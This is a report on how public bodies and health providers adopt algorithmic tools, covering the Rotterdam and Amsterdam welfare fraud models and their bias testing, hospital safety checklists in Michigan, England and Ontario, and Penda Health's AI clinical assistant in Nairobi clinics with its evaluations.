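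The interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, and the researchers found participants through their own contacts, mostly in larger cities. Smaller towns with fewer specialists may well be worse off. Official guidance does not always help. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute analysed 16 pieces of guidance and legislation and found "insufficient clarity" about how to apply concepts such as fairness when buying AI, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local authorities being left without adequate support to procure AI*.

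Johnson and colleagues found that most of the cities' AI never went through a competitive tender. Employees used free tools, paid for cheap subscriptions with a government purchasing card, accepted donated software or joined another government's contract. Vendors also added AI features to products the cities already had, and some refused to let the cities turn them off. Spending above a set limit triggers a full review, but a free transcription tool can expose as much private information as an expensive one. Some cities now require a separate AI review regardless of price. In Ontario, better scoring would improve the approved list, but it would not affect a clinic that buys its AI scribe elsewhere or a civil servant who opens a chatbot in a browser.

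## Amsterdam's welfare pilot and Rotterdam's untested model

Rotterdam and Amsterdam both used models to decide whose welfare claims to investigate. Rotterdam used its model for about four years and later said it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Amsterdam checked its model, Smart Check, for bias at each stage, found bias both before and during the live pilot, and abandoned the project in November 2023. Amsterdam's reasons are unusually easy to trace because the city gave journalists the model and code, and ran the journalists' tests on city data.

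### Rotterdam's unused test

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by a risk score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring each year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Some investigations only involved documents. In others, officials visited people's homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the scoring model, which used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

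Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data, which the city had disclosed by accident. In one experiment, the reporters scored two copies of the data, changing everyone's Dutch to poor in one and good in the other. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people in the copy with poor Dutch. It also gave young people higher scores, and age affected its scores more than any other input. Yet only 52 people in the training data were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of the same size. The reporters did not get the results of the investigations, so they could show who scored high but not who was wrongly flagged.

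Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. In a random sample of recipients, about 21% had broken a rule, deliberately or not. If "more accurate" refers to the share of investigations that found a broken rule, the model would have raised that share to about 32%, and about two in three investigations would still have found nothing.

Rotterdam could easily have tested its model for bias. The code included a script that checked whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the highest scores. The internal handbook for data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city also had suitable data for a fuller test, because it investigated some people at random, and those results were not distorted by anonymous tips or campaigns against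 particular groups. But no routine required anyone to run a test and act on the result.

The city's statements about this are not entirely consistent. It told reporters that it had never run code to test for disproportionate flagging, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. But it also said that its own assessments had found bias, and that it had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021. Perhaps staff had examined which variables the model used without measuring who received the highest risk scores.

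Outside auditors were more effective. In 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit concluded that attention to ethics in the city's use of algorithms was not yet widespread, according to the government's answers to parliamentary questions (Tweede Kamer, 2021). It also named fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to discrimination. A WIRED article on the Rainforest Journalism Fund site reports that the city paused the model after auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them. Rotterdam has since set up an advisory council of academics. Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues (2023), who work for the city, judged in *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering* that the foundation for governing algorithms was in place but the system still had to mature.

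### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam had earlier been less careful, using a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. When the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, officials wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, most of them from migrant families, of fraud.

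In Amsterdam a caseworker screens each new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was to take over the first screening. The city wanted it to outperform caseworkers, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and reduce the number of people investigated while increasing the share of investigations that found errors. The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

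The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type chosen because staff can see how much each input raises or lowers a score. It used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 went for further investigation.

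Smart Check was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, and if caseworkers had been quicker to see a problem in some groups' applications, the model could reproduce that pattern. The sample was also unrepresentative, because more than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Rotterdam's data was similarly skewed, with about half of its training cases marked as breaches.

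The city first tried the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This "pre-pilot", which resembled a hospital's silent trial, showed that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

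Amsterdam then tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, which few adopters do. They were also biased, but in the other direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, officials could have assumed that any bias in the model was new, or that human judgement was free of it.

### Four ways to measure fairness

Whether the original model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure of fairness. The published rates are enough to reconstruct what happened to 1,000 applicants from each group.

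| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
| Not flagged, and nothing to investigate | 393 | 226 |

Each fairness measure compares a different pair of these numbers.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | All flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
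| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last, where flags on them were more likely to be mistaken.

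The measures give different results because the share of applicants who warranted investigation differed between the groups. The table implies it was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Because the non-Dutch share was higher, a larger share of the flags on that group was correct. But the model also flagged non-Dutch applicants much more readily, so those who had done nothing wrong were more likely to be flagged. The 60% may be too high. If staff labelled non-Dutch applications more harshly, some of the 354 "correct" flags were wrong, and the false discovery rate understates the model's errors against this group.

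An equation links the measures. If *p* is the share of a group worth investigating, *s* the model's sensitivity for that group and *d* its false discovery rate, then

false positive rate = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

For Dutch applicants, *s* was about 44%, and the equation gives roughly 0.44 × 0.89 × 0.66, or 26%. For non-Dutch applicants, it gives 0.59 × 1.48 × 0.50, or 44%. If the city had made *s* and *d* equal for the two groups, the false positive rates would still have differed because *p* differed. An imperfect model therefore can't satisfy every measure at once when *p* differs between groups, although a more accurate model could reduce several of the gaps together.

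Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the percentage of all applicants in each group who are wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation does real harm and that every group should bear the same amount of that harm. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too much on the model's efficiency. Their choice is defensible, but even if they had fully equalised the share, a gap would have remained that most people would call unfair. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, an applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 26% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 34% chance if not, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate.

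### Correcting the bias

To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases with nothing to find. This weakened the link in the training data between traits common among non-Western applicants and cases worth investigating.

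On the pre-pilot data, this worked. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants became about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown. This was to be expected, because a model has to flag fewer non-Dutch people overall to flag fewer of them wrongly, and if it keeps the strongest cases, an even smaller share of the remaining flags will be mistakes. The gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked, also widened.

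Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had similarly warned that reweighting might help migrants on average and still leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, worse off. A city can test only the groups it thinks of, and each subdivision leaves fewer cases in each group.

### What happened in the live pilot

The live pilot ran for a few months in 2023, between April and August by most accounts, and Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The results were close to the opposite of what the city had wanted. More people faced investigation than when caseworkers had done the screening, and investigators were barely more likely to find a problem. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

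The rise in investigations is easier to explain. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low, which fits with training data in which over half the cases were worth investigating. Suppose that exactly half were, and that the scores were accurate for such data. A score of 0.56 would then mean a 56% chance that a case was worth investigating. But if only 7% of live applications are worth investigating, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of even, and an application with the same score has only about a 9% chance. To select applications with a true 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. This calculation is rough, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged and the true share may differ. The same effect makes an X-ray tool's flags less reliable where tumours are rare. Raising the threshold would have largely solved the problem.

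A higher threshold might not have removed the new bias, whose cause nobody has established. The reweighting may have overcorrected. It raised Western applicants' scores and lowered non-Western applicants' scores by amounts that suited the older data, and the live applicants may have been different. But the bias against men also reversed, even though the team had not tried to correct it, so reweighting is at most part of the explanation.

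Chance may also explain part of the gap between men and women. If the 1,600 applications had come equally from men and women, and the model had wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, the gap would be 22%. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve, even if the model treated both alike. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and refine the model. That was a reasonable request for measuring bias, but it would also have meant wrongly flagging more real applicants.

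Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The bias finding is plausible, given the small numbers. The claim of better performance is harder to accept because it conflicts with the journalists' analysis of the city's own data. That analysis also has weaknesses. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the reporters' tests itself, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

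### Why the city could stop

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The team would have preferred to continue, so ending the pilot depended on someone outside the team with the authority to overrule it.

The city's written aims made the result hard to dismiss. If the aim had been only to "modernise fraud detection", officials could have counted the extra investigations as a success, but Smart Check was supposed to reduce them. The earlier test of caseworkers also made the result hard to dismiss, because it gave the city a standard that the model had not beaten. De Koning described the approach as seeing whether the model would work, without assuming that it must.

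The memory of the childcare benefits scandal probably mattered at least as much as the statistics. After the scandal, a Dutch politician could expect to answer for a discriminatory algorithm. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Critics and journalists also made such a model more likely to come to light. De Zwart formally recommended ending the project in early November, and journalists had been requesting the city's documents since January.

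Stopping was also fairly easy for Amsterdam. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte. Its own staff had built the model, so the city had no vendor contract to break, and caseworkers had done the same screening only months before. The hospitals that relied on Epic's sepsis alarm had a harder choice, because the alarm was already part of their routine care.

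Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision to stop the pilot because it sent applicants back to a process the city knew was biased. The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Because caseworkers are also biased, the model's bias is a weaker reason for stopping. But the model still needed another advantage to justify replacing caseworkers, and in the pilot it led to more investigations without finding errors much more reliably.

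### The case against the pilot

Some of the people Smart Check would affect opposed it long before it went live. In late 2021, the city consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. "Everyone was against it," Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told reporters. The developers removed age and some other variables in response, but continued the project.

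De Koning thought that emotion and fear of another scandal would have prevented the council from ever agreeing. That may be right, but the council's main objection was to scoring people who had given no cause for suspicion. A pilot can measure how often a model is wrong, but it can't resolve whether a city should score these people at all. Elected councillors would normally decide that, but Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the city told them about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, after years of development.

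The pilot's errors then affected real applicants. A wrong flag could lead to requests for bank statements, a summons to an interview or a home visit, and could delay money the person urgently needed. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, and another employee made the final decision on the benefit. Staff also had training and instructions to guard against automation bias. These steps should have spared some people, but the number of investigations still rose.

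The city also gave up its best way to judge the model. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworkers' decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's. The Pulitzer Center article, written partly by the same newsroom, reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time. The register suggests that both could be true, because staff reviewed the applications after the model had labelled them, so their judgements were not independent. If fewer problems turned up in the summer of 2023 than a year earlier, the city could not tell whether the model was worse than the old screening or the applicants were more honest.

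The city could have avoided this by randomly sending half of the applications to Smart Check and half to caseworkers, so that the two groups of applicants differed only by chance. That would also have halved the number of people exposed to the model, though collecting enough cases would have taken longer. A silent trial alongside the caseworkers' screening would have exposed nobody, but the city would have learned little about people whom only the model would have flagged, unless it investigated some of them too.

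It was also unclear in advance what result would end the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that Groot Wassink stopped it because the city could not be certain of meeting its condition of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot could have provided that certainty, and neither could the caseworkers. A workable rule would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups, the number of applications needed to measure it and the person who would decide. The increase in flags needed a separate rule, because it could have shown up within a few hundred applications and the city could have paused to correct the threshold without waiting for the bias results.

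### What Amsterdam did next

The city went back to caseworkers. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, told reporters in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applicants again: "Niente, zero, nada." On 17 April 2024 the city council had agreed with the decision to stop. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

Ending the pilot did not address the bias the city had found in its staff's decisions. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a different pilot, in which investigators would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks are a sound way to look for human bias. If staff investigate women more often than men, but random checks find errors equally often in both, the extra suspicion of women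 is unfounded. The drawback is that the city must investigate some people it has no reason to suspect. By June 2025, the city had postponed a promised report on human bias several times.

The same letter shows how little the city could learn from complaints. Between 2021 and 2023 the city received 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated people, but it did not sort them by type. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description. As with incident reports in the American veterans' health service, a low count may only mean that nobody recorded the category.

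Amsterdam also tried to make the consequences of applicants' mistakes less severe. The letter promised lower fines and a clearer distinction between deliberate abuse and error. An amendment to the enforcement rules, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024), defined a breach of the duty to give information as a deliberate act aimed at misusing the benefit. These changes, unlike a better model, help people whether a caseworker or a computer singles them out.

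The city kept using algorithms after the pilot. Weeks before it ended, the city's executive had written that giving up algorithms altogether was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam (2023)). Since July 2025 the city has used software to pick out requests for tax relief that qualify, with an employee making the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. Another system compares self-employed people's answers with official data and grants about 5% of applications for a temporary benefit without staff involvement (Algorithm Register). De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. These two tools are used to find people who qualify for help, but only among those who have already asked for it.

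In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, which would rule out systems like Smart Check, and urged public bodies to stop using them at once (van Trigt, 2026, in *Amnesty International*). Amnesty's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that such profiling threatens privacy, the presumption of innocence and the right to social security, and that secrecy leaves people unable to challenge it. Amsterdam's openness addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the others.

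Few Dutch municipalities seem likely to repeat Amsterdam's tests. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that many find the national framework for responsible algorithms too complex or have never heard of it, and that entries in the public register are incomplete. It also calls algorithms bought from vendors a blind spot. Amsterdam could reweight Smart Check and give critics its code because its own staff had built it. A town that buys a similar product may not be able to do either.

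## How rollout changes results: hospital checklists and a Kenyan clinic network

A town would need more than Amsterdam's code to test a welfare model as that city did. Hospitals have tried for about twenty years to copy safety practices from one another, but the results have often been weaker than at the original hospital, even when the practice barely changed. A Kenyan clinic network had a similar problem within its own organisation. Its clinicians often left an AI assistant's most serious warnings unresolved until managers began tracking how they responded.

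### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care patients often need a central line, a tube into a large vein, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. In Michigan, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University led a programme to get staff to follow five known precautions: washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, avoiding the groin where possible and removing lines as soon as patients no longer needed them. A checklist set out the steps, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped one.

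*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported results from 103 intensive care units. The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. Because the mean started far above the median, a minority of units must have had very high rates, and much of the average improvement probably came from them. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show how far infections would have fallen without the programme.

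England tried to repeat the success with a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran from 2009 to 2011 and recruited nearly every intensive care unit in the country. In adult units the rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48, almost exactly the Michigan figure. But the units joined in stages, which allowed a comparison that Michigan had lacked. Each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infections that patients had picked up before intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell just as fast. Rates were evidently coming down across English hospitals anyway. The government had pressed hospitals on infection for years and had made nearly the same precautions official policy in 2007. (Units waiting to join could read about the programme and start early, so the comparison may hide some of its effect.)

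For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. At one unit, staff said the programme had transformed their care. At five it had strengthened work already under way, and at the other 11 it had changed little except data collection. Staff everywhere knew the precautions and mostly followed them. But staff at only eight of the 17 units understood that someone should go through the checklist while the doctor inserted the line, and only two units did this consistently.

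The same kind of infection figures had opposite effects in different units. Staff at the transformed unit were shocked by how high their rate was. A young consultant there had senior nurses watch each insertion, including his own, and interrupt if they saw a mistake. Elsewhere, staff dismissed high rates as bad data or took low rates, which weren't always accurate, as proof that they didn't need to change. One junior doctor described inserting lines with gloves as the only protection because the consultant on duty did it that way. A senior nurse said staff went "back to just tick boxing" when executives did nothing but chase missing figures.

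Michigan's programme also had advantages that England could not reproduce by copying the checklist. An admired university ran it with the state's hospital association, and the units met regularly to compare notes. A government agency ran the English version, and many staff associated the government's infection campaigns with targets and punishment. The English units did not meet again after two training events.

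The general downward trend is the best-supported explanation for England's fall in infections. Poor implementation helps to explain why units with room to improve did not do so. The programme probably works, but there is reason to think that Michigan's fall of more than 80% includes some improvement that would have happened without it. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomised trial in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the trend. They also cite a comparison in which in-hospital deaths fell more at 95 Michigan hospitals than at 364 others nearby, although deaths within 30 days did not clearly differ.

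The infection counts may also be unreliable, because a unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections. Among 17 English units that had their data checked, the number of samples per 100 patient-days ranged from about 5 to 40. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes the national surveillance programme that followed, which was meant to standardise the counting.

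### The surgical checklist

Surgical teams read parts of the surgical safety checklist aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Its 19 items include confirming the patient's identity, checking that antibiotics have been given and counting the instruments. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, including the United States, India and Tanzania. The study compared patients before and after each hospital introduced it.

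The results were impressive, and many health systems adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | 101 Ontario hospitals (2014) |
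|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither fall in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for deaths ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase, which rules out an effect close to the near-halving in the first study but not a worthwhile benefit. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

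The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that Ontario's result was disappointing most likely because its teams had not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in nearly all operations, but they had a public mandate to satisfy, and a nurse can tick every box while the surgeon is already working. Three months is also a short time to change how a surgical team talks. However, the first study had no control group, and its staff knew researchers were watching them. Its hospitals also started with twice Ontario's death rate, so they had more room to improve.

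*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) does provide evidence from a randomised trial that the checklist can help. The trial introduced it in random order across surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths could have been chance. Together, these studies suggest that the checklist prevents complications when teams use it properly. The original figure for deaths was probably too optimistic, and ordering teams to use the checklist does not guarantee a large reduction in complications or deaths.

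### Penda Health's AI assistant

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship and often works without a senior colleague to consult. In February 2024 Penda gave its clinical officers AI Consult, a language-model assistant that commented on a visit when they clicked a button. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

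Penda then redesigned the tool so that clinicians no longer had to request its advice. It now sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red warning appears in a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still leave her decision unchanged.

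Small details affected whether clinicians could use the advice. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid the alert fatigue seen with the sepsis alarm. Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

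*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025, although the two groups it compares add up to 39,579. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each clinic to receive the tool. For the rest, the software ran silently and recorded the warnings it would have given.

To count errors, 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They scored the history-taking, tests, diagnosis and treatment from one to five, and a score of one or two counted as an error. They did not know which clinicians had used AI, or that the study was about AI. From March onwards, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than visits without it.

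These relative figures don't show how common errors were. The published results imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the assistant and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. They also found a treatment error in about a third of the visits where the tool's last verdict on the treatment was green, so a clinician who took the green tick as proof of good care would often have been wrong.

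### Coaching, measurement and incentives

Managers left clinicians largely to themselves during the first month, apart from initial training. They then measured the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, which they called the "left in red" rate. It was 35% to 40% among clinicians who could see the warnings, about the same as among those who could not. Penda reviewed the red warnings, found them generally sound and concluded that it had to change how clinicians worked with the tool.

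From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and discussed cases in which a warning had improved care. Managers told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who did well. They also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit. Some had been writing them later, when the patient might already have collected the wrong medicine. The left-in-red rate dropped to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for those without it.

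The physicians' ratings mostly improved too. The table shows how many fewer errors the AI group made, relative to the other group, in each period.

| Type of error | First month | After managers stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active deployment, but the two periods differed in other ways. Engineers had made the software much faster during the first month, after finding that it slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. They had also adjusted its prompts, and the clinicians had gained practice. No group received the improved software without the coaching, so nobody can separate the effects. Chance could also explain the differences between the periods. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, a difference as large as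 the one for treatment would arise by chance about one time in 14, and a difference as large as the one for diagnosis about one time in six.

The left-in-red figures are stronger evidence because the comparison group barely changed. But they measure whether the notes met the software's criteria, and a clinician whose manager ranks her on that number might add a sentence to her notes just to turn the warning green. Some clinicians did not respond to the campaign. The tenth of clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates had got worse again by the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool.

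Clinicians also seemed to learn from the warnings. The share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, so clinicians were avoiding some mistakes before the software flagged them. Better care took longer, as clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. A clinic that adopted the software without allowing for the extra time might not get the same benefit.

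### OpenAI's part and the limits of the ratings

OpenAI paid for the study and helped with the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the company selected the physicians who rated the visits. Korom and Kiptinness hold stock options in Penda, which also had an interest in the results. Blinding the physicians made it difficult for anyone to bias their ratings, but it could not remove the sponsors' influence over which questions to study and which results to emphasise.

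The physicians rated visits from the notes alone, so a careful examination that the clinician barely recorded could look worse than an ordinary one with full notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement beyond chance of 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, but it would not correct a bias in favour of longer notes.

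Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Around 60% of patients gave no answer. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so, presumably because they had got the medicines they wanted.

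Penda's safety reports included two deaths, one in each group, that reviewers thought better use of AI Consult might have prevented. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician could not see the tool's red alerts because they were hidden for the study. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had access to the tool, but the visit took place early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Running a model silently protects patients from its errors, but it also keeps correct warnings from clinicians, as in the young adult's case.

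### The randomised trial

A trial designed around patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

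The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

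The notes improved again. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. NIHR Birmingham BRC headlined its June 2026 announcement "AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial", which is true of the notes but leaves out the main result. There was also no clear difference between the groups in correct antibiotic use for fever, although spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

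The assistant may still be useful despite this result. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was a large effect to expect from a tool that had cut treatment errors by 13%. Many patients with minor infections recover whatever the clinician does. The outcome could also miss serious problems that develop slowly. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her notice an infant's heart murmur, which led to treatment for a congenital defect. If she had sent the child home, he might have seemed no worse two weeks later.

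Clinicians also fully followed the advice in only 20% of the 1,000 red alerts that the family physicians examined, and partly followed it in 57%. The physicians judged 92% of these alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. They thought the clinician's decision about the advice was justified in only 28% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool because it was designed to measure the effect under ordinary conditions.

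We can't conclude that the coaching made the difference, because the trial did not compare coached clinicians with uncoached ones and measured a different outcome from the first study. The trial also assigned clinicians afresh, so some in its control group had probably just used the assistant for eleven weeks in the first study and learned from it. This may have reduced the measured difference between the groups. Newer models are much stronger than GPT-4o and may give better advice, but an adopter would still have to find out whether its staff act on it.

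### Whether safety culture improves outcomes

Supporters of high-reliability programmes hope to change the culture around such tools, so that staff act on warnings without a manager's prompting. Braithwaite, Herkes and colleagues (2017), in *Association between organisational and workplace cultures, and patient outcomes*, reviewed 62 studies and found that better cultures generally went with better results for patients, including fewer deaths and infections. Most of these studies only observed hospitals as they were, so the better cultures may not have caused the better results. A ward with enough nurses may have both a happier culture and healthier patients, and staff may rate their culture more highly because their patients do well.

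Evidence that deliberately changing a culture improves outcomes is much weaker. *The effectiveness of strategies to change organisational culture to improve healthcare performance* (Parmelli, Flodgren and colleagues, 2011) searched more than 4,000 records for controlled studies and found two, both at high risk of bias. It could not identify any strategy likely to work generally. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2011) compared nine hospitals in a broad safety programme with nine similar hospitals outside it. Care improved in both groups, and the programme added little that the researchers could detect, although it would have looked successful without the comparison group.

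*Implementing High-Reliability Organization Principles Into Practice* (Veazie, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) found that hospitals reported fewer serious safety events after HRO programmes that combined several measures and lasted at least two years. It rated the evidence as weak because the evidence for each programme came from a single study. Genesis Health System in Iowa, for example, reported that its rate of serious safety events had fallen to zero over nine years. Its count began with staff reports, and a risk specialist then decided which ones to investigate. Such a count can also fall because staff report less or the specialist classifies events more strictly, although these programmes usually encourage reporting.

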